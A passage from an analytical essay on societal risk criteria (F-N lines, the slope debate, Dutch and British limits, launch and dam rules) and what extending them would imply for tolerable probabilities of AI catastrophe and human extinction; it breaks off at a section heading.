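| 50% chance of 400 deaths | 77 | 200 | 80,000 |
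| One-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths | 9 | 200 | 40 billion |

Sunstein's ranking requires an exponent above 1 but not necessarily 2, which makes the last problem a million times worse than the first. The argument from recovery suggests that the harm per death jumps when an accident is large enough to destroy a village, a country's institutions or a civilisation, so it doesn't lead to a constant slope either. A slope of 2 makes each death in a 20-person accident count twice as much as each death in a 10-person accident, although neither accident is likely to destroy a town.

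### The case for a slope of 1

The argument for a slope of 1 is that dying is just as bad for someone who dies alone as for someone who dies with 99 others. A regulator who gives extra weight to large accidents will sometimes save fewer lives.

Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two safety measures. The first would prevent an accident that kills 100 people and has a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, saving an average of 0.01 lives a year. The second would prevent accidents that kill one person each and happen five times a century, saving an average of 0.05 lives a year. With an exponent of 2, each type of accident's score is its frequency times the square of its death toll. The large accident scores 1 and the small ones score 0.05, so the regulator chooses the first measure. On average, four more people die per century than if the regulator had weighted every death equally. A supporter of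 slope 2 has to explain what justifies those extra deaths.

Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life, so it gives the same answer as a slope of 1. Each death counts the same whether the deaths occur in one accident or many.

Deaths are not obviously worse when they happen together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has a defect, though nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether they travel together or separately, but traveling together makes it much less likely that some of them will have to mourn the others. But the US President and Vice President travel separately so that one accident cannot kill both. Whether traveling together is better depends on what the survivors would lose.

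Aversion to large accidents can also conflict with fairness. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. If each instead faces an independent 50% risk, the risk is shared equally and the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a one in four chance that both die. Rheinberger and Treich trace the general result to the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who showed in 1980 that when individual risks are independent, making them more equal makes the number of deaths more variable. A regulator who dislikes large death tolls therefore has a reason to leave risk concentrated on a few people.

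### What people choose in experiments

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, concluded from several studies that there was insufficient reason to think the public is especially averse to large accidents. In one experiment, they asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

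Most later studies had similar results. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich collected, 13 showed a preference for the riskier distribution, with a chance of many deaths and a chance of few or none. Three showed aversion to large death tolls, and three were mixed.

Abrahamsson and Tehler (2006), in *Risk preferences regarding multiple fatalities*, estimated the exponent by studying 87 people in Sweden with professional or academic knowledge of risk management. Each participant compared two gambles with people's lives and gave the number of deaths that would make them equally bad. Each answer became part of the next comparison, which produced a series of death tolls separated by equal steps in how bad the participant considered them. If the gaps between the numbers widen as the tolls rise, each additional death counts for less than the one before. Most participants' answers had this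 pattern between 0 and 1,000 deaths, so their exponents were below 1.

In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) gave lay people and hazard experts two tasks involving accidents with 1 to 100 potential deaths. Neither group was more averse to one large accident than to many small ones with the same total deaths. From participants' choices between road safety policies, he estimated an exponent of 0.84 on the number of deaths, which makes an accident with 100 deaths about as bad as 48 accidents with one death each. Participants said afterwards that they would hold the authorities responsible for repeated small accidents, but regarded rare large ones as bad luck.

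One experiment suggests that official policy may not match what the public wants. Rheinberger and Bründl (2008), in *Standing in the Shoes of Hazard Managers*, asked 450 lay people which of two roads they would protect from avalanches. The roads differed in how often avalanches hit them and how many people were likely to die. The participants' choices implied an average exponent below 1, while Swiss government agencies were using an exponent above 1 to evaluate the same sort of risk.

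In a study of the London Underground, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

The exceptions involve people and hazards that may be more relevant to AI. Hubert and colleagues (1991) found strong aversion to large accidents among 22 senior French administrators, who were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of their own position. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found aversion when they asked about nuclear power station accidents that would kill 4,000 to 20,000 people. Participants focused on the number of deaths and paid little attention to the probability of an accident. People are used to driving and feel more control over it than over a nuclear accident. Catastrophic AI risk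 is more like the nuclear case, so the road experiments are weak evidence of how people would judge it.

The count of 13 out of 19 also overstates the evidence. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to distribute a scarce medicine among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same low dose, leaving each with a 10% risk of death, or give 50 of them a higher dose and the rest nothing, leaving risks of 5% and 15%. All but one chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe, because equal doses make the number of deaths slightly more variable. But ten people die on average either way, and participants almost always chose the option they considered fairer.

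An exponent estimated from people's stated choices also depends partly on how the researcher words the question. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described a disease expected to kill 600 people and asked participants to choose between two programmes. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die and a one-third chance that nobody would. When the programmes were described in terms of deaths, 78% of participants chose the gamble, but when the same programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome.

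All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. Only one of the 19 results involved more than 100,000 deaths. Psychologists have found that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total rises. If that explains the results, an exponent below 1 may reflect how hard it is to imagine many deaths, and the participants might reject that exponent as a rule for public policy.

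Slovic and colleagues went further and rejected any formula based only on the number of deaths. They argued that people also treat an accident as a signal of what might happen in the future. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station killed nobody at the time, but it damaged public confidence in nuclear power across the United States. A bus crash that kills 30 people may change very little, because the risk of bus crashes is already familiar.

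If they are right, no slope can capture the indirect harm of accidents, because two accidents with the same N can have very different effects. An AI system that killed three people in a way its developers had thought impossible could be a more important warning than a familiar kind of accident that killed 100, but it would count as the smaller event on an F-N graph.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

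Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that criterion lines of any slope can lead to unreasonable or inconsistent conclusions.

The unreasonable conclusions arise because the verdict depends on a single point. To apply a criterion line, the analyst divides the hazard's F by the limit at every N and looks at the highest ratio. If it is above 1, the hazard fails. The rest of the curve makes no difference. Consider two hazards under the British line F = 10⁻²/N:

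| | Accidents | Highest ratio of F to the limit | Verdict | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | Exactly on the line at every N up to 1,000 | 1.0 | Pass | 0.075 |
| Hazard B | One type, with 100 deaths at 1.1×10⁻⁴ a year | 1.1 | Fail | 0.011 |

Hazard A passes even though it kills nearly seven times as many people on average as hazard B. Its F is higher than hazard B's for every number of deaths except 91 to 100, where hazard B's is at most 10% higher. Only hazard A can kill more than 100 people, so even someone who particularly fears large accidents should prefer hazard B.

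Few real sites would follow the line as closely as hazard A does, but the example shows how much risk can differ between two hazards that both only just pass. If hazard B's frequency fell to 10⁻⁴, it would pass with 0.01 expected deaths. Høj uses this comparison to show that two equally "acceptable" systems can differ in risk by a factor of 7.5. With accidents of up to eight billion deaths, the factor could be as high as 23.

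A steeper line has the same problem, even if we accept a slope of 2 and measure harm by the square of the number of deaths. Under the Dutch line extended down to one death, a hazard with one type of accident exactly at the limit has an expected harm of 0.001 a year. A hazard that follows the line up to 1,000 deaths has an expected harm of 0.0133 a year, about 13 times as much, yet both just meet the criterion.

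The proof of inconsistency concerns what happens when a regulator assesses two systems together. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, set it out using a deliberately lax limit of F = 1/N for each system:

1. System 1 has an accident with 10 deaths at a frequency of 0.1 a year. The limit at 10 deaths is 0.1, so the system is just tolerable.
2. System 2 has an accident with 100 deaths at 0.01 a year. The limit at 100 deaths is 0.01, so it is also just tolerable.
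3. If each system may have a frequency of 1/N, the two together may have 2/N. Since both are exactly at the limit separately, they should be exactly at the limit together.
4. Together, they have accidents with 10 or more deaths at 0.11 a year, and the combined limit is 0.2. The ratio is 0.55. At 100 deaths, the frequency is 0.01 and the limit is 0.02, a ratio of 0.5.
5. The highest ratio is therefore 0.55, and the combined system passes with plenty of room.

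This inconsistency can turn a fail into a pass. If both accidents were 50% more frequent, each system would exceed its own limit by half and fail. Assessed together, their highest ratio would be 0.825 and they would pass. An operator could therefore get two intolerable plants classed as tolerable by describing them as one. Two systems that pass separately will also pass together when a regulator adds their limits.

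One could dispute step 3, since a regulator might apply the original limit of 1/N to the two systems together. They would then fail, because 0.11 is above 0.1. But the verdict would still depend on where the regulator draws the boundary of a system.

Evans and Verlander propose minimising expected disutility instead, meaning the average harm from accidents. The analyst scores how bad an accident of each size would be, multiplies each score by the frequency of such accidents, and adds up the results. If every death counts equally, the total is the expected number of deaths. In the proof, each system has one expected death a year. A limit of one for each system gives a limit of two for both together, which the combined system exactly meets, so whether the systems pass no longer depends on how the regulator divides them.

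This method can also account for aversion to large accidents. An analyst can raise the number of deaths to a power above 1 or, as Høj suggests, estimate the indirect costs of each accident and include them. Unlike with a criterion line, every accident contributes to the result. Hazard A comes out about seven times worse than hazard B with an exponent of 1, and about 18 times worse with an exponent of 2.

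In *Seven Myths of Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2000) objects to judging risks by averages at all, arguing that it matters who imposes a risk, who benefits from it and whether the people exposed have agreed to it. A factory might bring Sweden more benefit than harm, yet its neighbours could bear all the health risk and receive only a small share of the money. Hansson would require the factory's owners to justify exposing each neighbour, not just to show that total benefits outweigh total risks. His objection also applies to F-N lines, because they ignore who dies and who benefits. A limit on individual risk deals with part of the problem, but someone can still be exposed to a small risk, without agreeing to it, for another person's profit.

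### Criterion lines as a first filter

Defenders of criterion lines can reply that regulators don't base the whole decision on them. DNV's *Risk criteria* (2017), from a company that advises industry on safety, says it is usually impractical to divide risks simply into acceptable and unacceptable. Hazard A would be in the British tolerable region, so its operator would still have to look for ways to reduce its 0.075 expected deaths a year. The line identifies the cases that need urgent attention, and a more detailed analysis settles the rest.

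This reply is good for hazards that pass the criterion but weaker for those that fail. Rheinberger and Treich describe a process in which regulators first discard the options that exceed the criterion, then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. If hazards A and B were two designs for the same plant, the regulator would discard B, the safer design, before comparing costs and benefits. Here the designer could make B pass by making its accident 10% rarer, but in other cases the change might be impossible or very expensive.

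The reply doesn't resolve the inconsistency either, because an operator can still get two plants through the filter by combining them. Regulators can reduce this problem by defining in advance what counts as one activity, as HSE tried to do. They can also calculate expected deaths alongside the F-N curve, which would show the difference between hazards A and B.

Criterion lines have a practical advantage over expected disutility because they may be easier to agree on. To use expected disutility, a regulator has to decide how bad each death toll is and set a limit on the total. People who disagree about one large accident may never agree on these figures, but they may still agree that a plant should not kill 50 people more than once in 5,000 years. Rheinberger and Treich accept that such criteria are common, but doubt that they are a sound basis for decisions without a better theoretical foundation.

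### What the slope implies for far larger death tolls

The British and Dutch lines differ by a factor of 10,000 at 1,000 deaths, ten million at a million deaths, and 80 billion at eight billion deaths. Only a factor of ten comes from their different heights at one death. The rest comes from their different slopes, so anyone who extends an industrial line to AI needs a good reason for the slope they choose.

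Someone who counts every life equally would still demand very low probabilities for the largest disasters, because so many people would die, even without any special aversion to disasters. If the British line continued to eight billion deaths, the limit for human extinction would be 1.25×10⁻¹² a year. That is 0.01 expected deaths a year, the same as for a single type of accident at the limit for any other N.

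Public alarm cannot justify a slope of 2 at this scale. Alarm and distrust are survivors' reactions, so they would not occur if everyone died. With a slope of 2 and Høj's figure of 7 million francs for a single death, an accident with about 3,800 deaths would count as more than the world's yearly output, and one with a million deaths as 70,000 years of output. It is hard to see how the indirect harm could be that large, even after such a disaster.

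The argument from recovery is stronger for very large disasters. The deaths of a billion people could destroy the institutions that keep the survivors alive, and extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. But these are reasons to add a large penalty where recovery becomes doubtful or impossible, which Evans and Verlander's method allows. They don't justify treating an accident as a hundred times worse for every tenfold increase in deaths, from ten deaths upward.

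The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued extinction at $28 million per life to reflect the horror of the event, or $336 quadrillion for a future population of 12 billion. His figure per life is about 3.5 times the one the US Environmental Protection Agency was using when Rheinberger and Treich wrote, whereas a slope of 2 would multiply the value of each life by 12 billion. Other authors consider even Posner's total far too low because of what else extinction would destroy, but that reasoning doesn't support a slope of 2 for ordinary accidents.

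If we took the exponent of 0.84 from the road safety experiment literally, the deaths of eight billion people would be about as bad as 210 million separate deaths. A line with that slope and the same height as the British line at one death would allow extinction 38 times as often as the British line does. But Rheinberger's participants were choosing between policies for ordinary road accidents, so we can learn very little from their answers about how bad people would judge human extinction to be.

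Some writers on AI have adopted a slope of 1 or more without discussing this dispute. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) states society's risk tolerance as F × N^α ≤ k, where k is a constant and α is at least 1. It concludes that the acceptable probability of catastrophe tends towards zero as AI systems become more capable and potentially more damaging. Any positive slope makes the limit fall as the potential damage grows. But if damage means deaths among people now alive, it cannot exceed about eight billion, so the limit falls no lower than 1.25×10⁻¹² a year on the British line and about 1.6×10⁻²³ on the Dutch line.

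## Extending a line drawn for one site to a worldwide technology

The extinction limits of 1.25×10⁻¹² and 1.6×10⁻²³ a year come from applying limits for a single chemical plant to all the world's AI. They also depend on extending lines that regulators drw for accidents with tens to thousands of deaths to cover billions. These are separate problems, and the first alone can change the limit by several orders of magnitude.

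### What the limit applies to

Industrial limits apply to a plant or reactor for a year, a rocket launch, or an hour of flight. A limit on AI could apply to a model, a developer, or the whole industry, and could cover a year, a release, or a single query.

In *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, Spouge and Skjong (2015) review the criteria of several industries and warn that risk per kilometre can mislead when people compare fast transport with slow. If a plane flying at 800 kilometres an hour and a ferry sailing at 40 have the same risk per hour, the plane's risk per kilometre is 20 times lower.

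Like the aviation limit per flight-hour, a limit per query would allow more total risk as people used AI more. A limit on the whole industry would avoid this, but a regulator can't enforce it without telling each developer its share of the risk. In *A framework for risk criteria for critical infrastructures*, Vrijling, van Gelder and colleagues (2004) ask more generally how certain anyone can be that limits on the parts of a complex system, such as a country, keep the whole within its own limit.

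### From a national limit to a limit for one site

Vrijling and other Dutch engineers had already worked out a way to go from the whole to the parts, which TU Delft sets out in its chapter on safety standards. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed the starting point in 1985. It is a test of the deaths that one kind of hazard causes across the whole country:

E + kσ ≤ 100β

E is the expected number of deaths a year. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the toll varies from year to year, and k, which the committee set at 3, is the weight given to that variation. The policy factor, β, is higher for risks that people choose and benefit from. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car and 0.01 for a factory whose neighbours get nothing from it.

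Including the standard deviation makes rare, large accidents count for more. A system with a 10⁻² chance per year of killing one person and a system with a 10⁻⁴ chance per year of killing 100 people both have 0.01 expected deaths a year. Their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1, so they score 0.31 and 3.01 on the test.

The limit for a single site then follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the country has N_A independent sites, and each has one type of accident, which kills N people with a probability of p a year.
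2. The national expected deaths are N_A × p × N, and the standard deviation is about N × √(N_A × p).
3. When accidents are rare, the standard deviation is much the larger of the two, so the test becomes k × N × √(N_A × p) ≤ 100β.
4. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives p ≤ C/N², where C = (100β / (k√N_A))².

With 1,000 sites, k = 3 and β = 0.03, C is 10⁻³, which gives the Dutch line of 10⁻³/N². We can check this at 1,000 deaths, where the line allows each site a frequency of 10⁻⁹ a year. Together, the 1,000 sites have 0.001 expected deaths a year and a standard deviation of 1, so they score about 3, which equals 100 × 0.03. In this derivation, the slope of 2 comes from the standard deviation, not from a separate judgement about large accidents.

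The formula reproduces the Dutch line only with a β of 0.03. TU Delft's table gives factories a β of 0.01, which would make the line nine times stricter. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues report in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that the government first developed the line for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas, then applied it to every site covered by the European directive on major accident hazards, however large. So the formula probably justifies the line after the fact rather than explaining its origin.

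The way C depends on the number of sites is useful for AI. With ten times as many sites, each site's limit is ten times stricter, so the national total stays the same. For the whole Dutch chemical industry, that total is 1/N², which allows an accident with 1,000 or more deaths once in a million years. The limit for a single site allows such an accident once in a billion years.

Suppose every country allowed its chemical industry as much risk per head as the Dutch formula does. The world has about 480 times as many people as the Netherlands, so the worldwide total would be about 480/N². Someone who compares AI to the world's chemical industry would start from that line, while someone who compares it to one plant would start from 10⁻³/N², which is 480,000 times lower.

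The first comparison seems fairer, since AI is an industry rather than a single plant. But it assumes that every site uses its full allowance, when many are well below the line. It also adds up allowances for accidents that chemical plants can't have. A plant with 5,000 people within range of an accident uses none of its allowance for accidents that kill a million, so no government has ever had to tolerate the total risk.

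### Dividing an AI limit among developers

If an international regulator applied the conventional British line, F = 10⁻²/N, to the whole AI industry, the limit for events killing a million or more people would be 10⁻⁸ a year. If ten developers shared that limit equally, and each split its share equally among four models in use, the limit would be 10⁻⁹ a year for each developer and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each model.

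| Unit | Number of units | Each unit's limit for a million or more deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 1 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Developer | 10 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Model | 40 | 2.5×10⁻¹⁰ |

If the regulator gave each model the full 10⁻⁸ instead, the industry's total frequency could reach 4×10⁻⁷ a year, and every new model would add to it. To keep the total fixed, the regulator would have to cut everyone's share whenever a developer entered the market or released another model. Existing developers would then have a reason to object to newcomers, and smaller developers might find their share too small to use.

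Equal shares are simple but may be wasteful. Jonkman and colleagues point out that the Dutch apply similar societal criteria to sites where reducing risk costs very different amounts. *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008) argues that the lines should vary with those costs. For AI, this would give the largest shares to the developers for whom safety is most expensive. That would save money overall, but it would reward developers for building systems that are hard to make safe.

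The Dutch government also had to decide how finely to divide the limit when it revised its flood standards. The old standards applied to a whole dike ring, an area enclosed by dikes and high ground. The new ones apply to stretches of dike between a few kilometres and more than 30 kilometres long, according to *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, because a breach can do far more damage in some places than in others. The same reasoning favours limits per model, since one developer may offer both a harmless transcription tool and a system that can help design viruses.

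All these calculations assume that the units fail independently, but even dikes can fail together in a single storm. Jonkman and colleagues estimated national flood risk by adding the curves of the separate dike rings, as if two could never flood at once. They then noted that the 1953 flood broke through in about 140 places, in about ten of today's dike rings.

AI developers could also fail together, if their models shared a flaw or one group of attackers used several of them. Suppose each of the ten developers uses its full share of the British limit for an accident that kills a million people. If the accidents never coincide, the industry's frequency of such accidents is 10⁻⁸ a year. If they always coincide and kill different people, ten million die with a frequency of 10⁻⁹ a year, which is still exactly on the British line. Under the Dutch line, each developer's share is 10⁻¹⁶ a year,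 but the industry's limit for ten million deaths is 10⁻¹⁷. If the accidents always coincided, ten developers who each complied would together exceed that limit tenfold.

### Merging and splitting limits: the American launch rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, used to set a separate limit for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic gas and blast waves that reach distant buildings. Each hazard could cause no more than 30×10⁻⁶ expected casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public per launch. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 1×10⁻⁴ expected casualties from all three hazards combined.

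The new limit of 1×10⁻⁴ expected casualties is slightly higher than the sum of the old limits, 90×10⁻⁶, and rounding raises it further in practice. The FAA rounds the calculated risk to one significant figure because the calculation is too uncertain to support more, so a launch with 149×10⁻⁶ expected casualties is treated as 1×10⁻⁴ and passes. Merging the limits also lets an operator use the whole allowance on one hazard. A rocket with 80×10⁻⁶ expected casualties from debris and none from gas or blast would have failed under the old rule and passes now.

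The FAA had reasonable grounds for the change. The US Air Force had relaxed its own limit after more than 5,000 launches under the old one, and NASA had adopted the same figure as the Air Force. The FAA also expected the change to save it and the industry at least $8 million in exemption paperwork. It kept the limit on risk to any one person at one in a million.

A regulator of AI could likewise set separate limits for misuse, malfunction and loss of control, or a single limit for the total. A single limit is more logical because a death matters equally whichever of the three caused it. However, it makes the result depend on the least reliable of the three estimates, because a developer who underestimates the risk of loss of control can allow more risk of misuse and still appear to meet the limit.

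Splitting a limit can matter as much as merging several. The FAA set separate limits of 1×10⁻⁴ each for launch and reentry because a spacecraft can be checked in orbit before anyone decides to bring it down. ACTA, an engineering firm, replied that a spacecraft that fails the check may eventually fall to Earth uncontrolled, and that neither limit would cover that risk. The FAA agreed but said the law lets it license only deliberate reentries.

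The FAA still sets one risk limit for the whole of a flight that doesn't reach orbit. It classed SpaceX's early Starship tests as suborbital because they fell just short of orbit. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* records that SpaceX asked for two limits of 1×10⁻⁴ instead of one, which would double the permitted risk of the same flight. An AI developer could similarly ask for three separate limits, one each for training a model, using it internally and selling access to it.

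The launch rule also has no yearly cap. A hundred launches a year, each at the limit, would add up to 0.01 expected casualties, and a thousand would add up to 0.1.

### Decisions that happen once

An F-N curve needs a frequency per year, which a chemical plant has because it runs year after year. Koessler and colleagues expect that much of the risk from the most advanced AI could come from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. In one of their examples, a company that deploys a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon, which is a probability per decision rather than a yearly frequency.

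Dividing the probability by the number of years the model will be in use gives a yearly figure, but a developer could lower that figure by claiming that its model will have a long life. Suppose a release has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a million deaths at some point. Over ten years, this is 10⁻⁸ a year, which just meets the British line for the whole industry, but over two years it is 5×10⁻⁸ a year, which fails. The release is equally likely to kill a million people in both cases.

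A limit per decision, like the limit per launch, avoids this problem. It needs a separate limit on the annual total, because 40 releases a year with a probability of 10⁻⁷ each would add up to 4×10⁻⁶ a year.

Some decisions may be made only once, such as whether to build the first system that could escape human control. A regulator could compare the risk from such a decision with the total risk allowed over a long period. A limit of 10⁻⁸ a year allows 10⁻⁶ over a century. A single decision could use all of that and stay within the limit only if no other use of AI in that century carried any risk of a million deaths, which is implausible and would be difficult to enforce.

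### The lines at a million deaths and beyond

The table treats AI as one site and extends the British and Dutch lines to 8.2 billion deaths, roughly the current world population.

| Deaths (N) | UK line, 10⁻²/N, per year | Dutch line, 10⁻³/N², per year | UK limit divided by Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹³ | 1 million |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10 million |
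| 8.2 billion | 1.2×10⁻¹² | 1.5×10⁻²³ | 82 billion |

Only the first row is close to the accidents regulators had in mind. The others are extrapolations that no regulator has adopted. They extend a British line whose slope is a convention and a Dutch line that was never a strict limit.

The British limit of 1.2×10⁻¹² a year means once in 820 billion years, about 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch limit means once in about 7×10²² years. If we compare AI to the world's chemical industry instead of a single site, the Dutch limit for extinction rises to about 7×10⁻¹⁸ a year. That is still far below the British limit for a single site, so at this death toll the slope of the line matters more than whether it is applied to one site or a whole industry.

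### The clash with the individual limit

An individual risk limit of one in a million a year allows 8,200 expected deaths a year from an event that would kill everyone. That is about 800,000 times as many as the extended British line allows.

The two kinds of limit diverge when one accident can kill enough people. For an accident that would kill everyone exposed, the British line becomes stricter than one in a million when more than 10,000 people are exposed, and the Dutch line when 32 or more are.

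Dutch flood engineers found the same divergence between individual and societal limits. In a TU Delft example, there are 100 dike rings, the individual limit is 10⁻⁵ a year, and a flood has a one in ten chance of killing any given resident. The individual limit therefore allows each dike ring to flood once in 10,000 years. With a β of 0.1, the formula for C gives a societal line of 0.11/N², which is stricter than once in 10,000 years for floods that kill more than about 33 people. The engineers' rule is to calculate what the individual limit, the societal limit and a cost-benefit analysis would each require, then apply the strictest. By that rule, meeting the individual limit would not be enough for AI.

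A developer could object that the extended British line is unreasonable for a technology that everyone uses. For a hazard with one type of accident, the line allows 0.01 expected deaths a year, whether the hazard is a chemical plant that serves one region or AI that could serve billions of people. Dutch traffic kills about 650 people a year, and nobody proposes a limit of 0.01 for that. If the permitted number of deaths rose in proportion to the number of people who benefit, the individual limit would be the right one, because 8,200 deaths among 8.2 billion people is the same rate as 17 among 17 million.

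This objection is stronger than it first appears, because a slope of 1 counts every death equally. The factor of 800,000 therefore comes entirely from comparing 8,200 expected deaths with 0.01. Anyone defending the line has to explain why the permitted number of expected deaths shouldn't grow with the number of beneficiaries, or argue that losing everyone at once is worse than losing the same number over time.

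The 1985 Dutch test takes the second approach, and it avoids the mismatch between a site and an industry because it applies to a whole country. An event with a 10⁻⁶ annual probability of killing all 17 million people in the Netherlands has an expected toll of 17 deaths a year, with a standard deviation of 17,000, so it scores about 51,000. The limit is 1 for a factory whose neighbours get no benefit from it, and only 10,000 even for mountain climbing, which people choose freely.

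But nearly all of that score comes from the standard deviation. If k were zero, so that only expected deaths counted, the event would score 17. That would still exceed the limit for a factory, but it would be well below the limit of 100 for a risk like driving. So whether the individual limit is adequate depends partly on how AI's benefits compare with those of cars, and partly on how much worse it is for everyone to die together.

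### Where regulators stop the line

Regulators who foresaw very large accidents seldom extended the line indefinitely. At 1,000 deaths, Hong Kong's societal line drops vertically from 10⁻⁶ a year to 10⁻⁹. *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong*, by Hung and Lee (2020) of the territory's environmental regulator, explains that the cut-off keeps hazardous plants away from crowded districts and new housing away from the plants. It calls any frequency below 10⁻⁹ a year "effectively non-credible". The apparent ban on accidents with more than 1,000 deaths therefore limits their frequency to once in a billion years.

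The cut-off is practical because a plant can only kill the people near it. Hong Kong moved oil depots and a government explosives depot, the latter from an island near the city to caverns on a remote bay. The number of people whose individual risk from hazardous plants was above 10⁻⁵ a year fell from about 83,000 in 1987 to zero by 2000. A developer can't move an AI system away from the people it might harm, at least if both are on the same internet, so complying with such a cut-off would mean restricting what the system can do or who can use it.

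A regulator also has to decide who may declare an accident non-credible. In 2002 Hong Kong's airport authority obtained a permit for a fuel depot. The safety study had identified the sudden loss of a tank's entire contents as a possible accident but left it out of the risk calculation because it was so unlikely. The owner of a nearby steel mill went to court and lost twice before the Court of Final Appeal quashed the permit in 2006. An AI developer might likewise be tempted to leave the worst outcomes out of its risk calculation by calling them too unlikely.

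Dam regulators have tended to flatten the line instead. F-N charts are the most common societal criteria among authorities that explicitly consider risk in dam safety decisions, according to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*. In the Australian National Committee on Large Dams' 2003 guidelines, the limit for existing dams falls as the number of deaths rises, reaching 10⁻⁵ a year at 100 deaths, and stays there for any larger number. The committee reasoned that engineers can't realistically assure a lower probability of failure with current knowledge and technology. For dams that could kill more than 1,000 people, the US Army Corps of Engineers reviews risks and benefits case by case rather than automatically treating a frequency below 10⁻⁶ a year as tolerable.

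Hong Kong set a stricter limit for the largest accidents than a straight line would give, and the Australian committee set a laxer one. The table shows what each rule would imply for AI if extended to death tolls that were never considered when it was written.

| Rule | Limit just above 1,000 deaths, per year | Limit at 1 million deaths, per year | Limit at 8.2 billion deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
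| UK line, extended | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.2×10⁻¹² |
| Hong Kong's cut-off | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Australian line for existing dams | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |

Hong Kong's rule is the strictest of the three up to ten million deaths. Above that, the extended British line is stricter, because Hong Kong's rule ignores accidents rarer than once in a billion years. This leaves out at most a millionth of an expected death a year for an accident that kills 1,000 people, but up to 8.2 expected deaths a year for one that kills everyone.

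Applied to human extinction, the flattened dam line would allow 82,000 expected deaths a year. The number of people living downstream limits how many a dam failure can kill, so the expected deaths under a flat line are limited too. Engineers also justify the flat line by what they can achieve with existing dams that people depend on for water and power. That would be a poor reason to accept the same frequency from an AI system that nobody has built yet.

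### From thousands of deaths to billions

Part of the industrial limits applies to AI without extrapolation. Since F includes every larger accident, a site that meets the British line at 1,000 deaths can't have an accident that kills a million people, or everyone, more often than 10⁻⁵ times a year. For the Dutch line, the figure is 10⁻⁹. Anyone who accepts these limits for a site, and thinks AI should be at least as safe, has to accept them as upper bounds for AI, though the 82,000 expected deaths show that they are loose.

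Going any lower means relying on the slope far from the evidence. HSE's official point is at 50 deaths, and the world's population of 8.2 billion is more than 160 million times that. The Dutch engineers justified their national test with accident statistics. They reasoned that societies have balanced risks against costs over time, so observed death rates are roughly the ones people accept. No accident has killed a billion people, so there are no statistics on how a society would balance risks against costs at that scale.

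Dutch floods suggest that the extrapolation can fail much sooner, at death tolls in the hundreds and thousands. Jonkman and colleagues calculated, for each dike ring, the lowest line of slope 2 that its F-N curve would not cross. The highest was for IJsselmonde, near Rotterdam, where they put the chance of a flood at 2.5×10⁻⁴ a year and the average toll at about 1,340 deaths. Its line was 150/N², 150,000 times higher than the line for a Dutch chemical plant, and the country was living with both risks. The flood estimate assumed that the dikes met the standards of the time.

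Defenders of the industrial line can answer that the Dutch didn't choose to have the sea next to them, and that the government tightened the flood standards once it had calculated the risk. The new standards should make a flood with more than 100 deaths 15 to 20 times rarer nationally, but even a 20-fold reduction would leave IJsselmonde's risk at 7,500 times the industrial line. People choose to build AI, as they do chemical plants, which is a reason to prefer the stricter industrial benchmark but not evidence that the line is valid at a million deaths.

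The British figures depend only on counting every death equally and allowing 0.01 expected deaths a year, so they don't require data about huge accidents. A critic who finds 0.01 too strict for a worldwide technology can propose 100 instead, which changes the limits to 10⁻⁴ a year for a million deaths and 1.2×10⁻⁸ a year for extinction. The Dutch figures have no comparable basis, because they assume that the harm per death keeps growing at the same rate from ten deaths to eight billion, and nobody has evidence for that.

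## What probability of human extinction could be tolerated

No regulator appears to have set a limit on the yearly probability of human extinction, so there is no official figure to compare with the extended industrial lines. But physicists have twice had to decide whether to go ahead with a project that might, in theory, destroy all life on Earth, first with the atomic bomb and later with a particle collider.

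### Compton's three in a million

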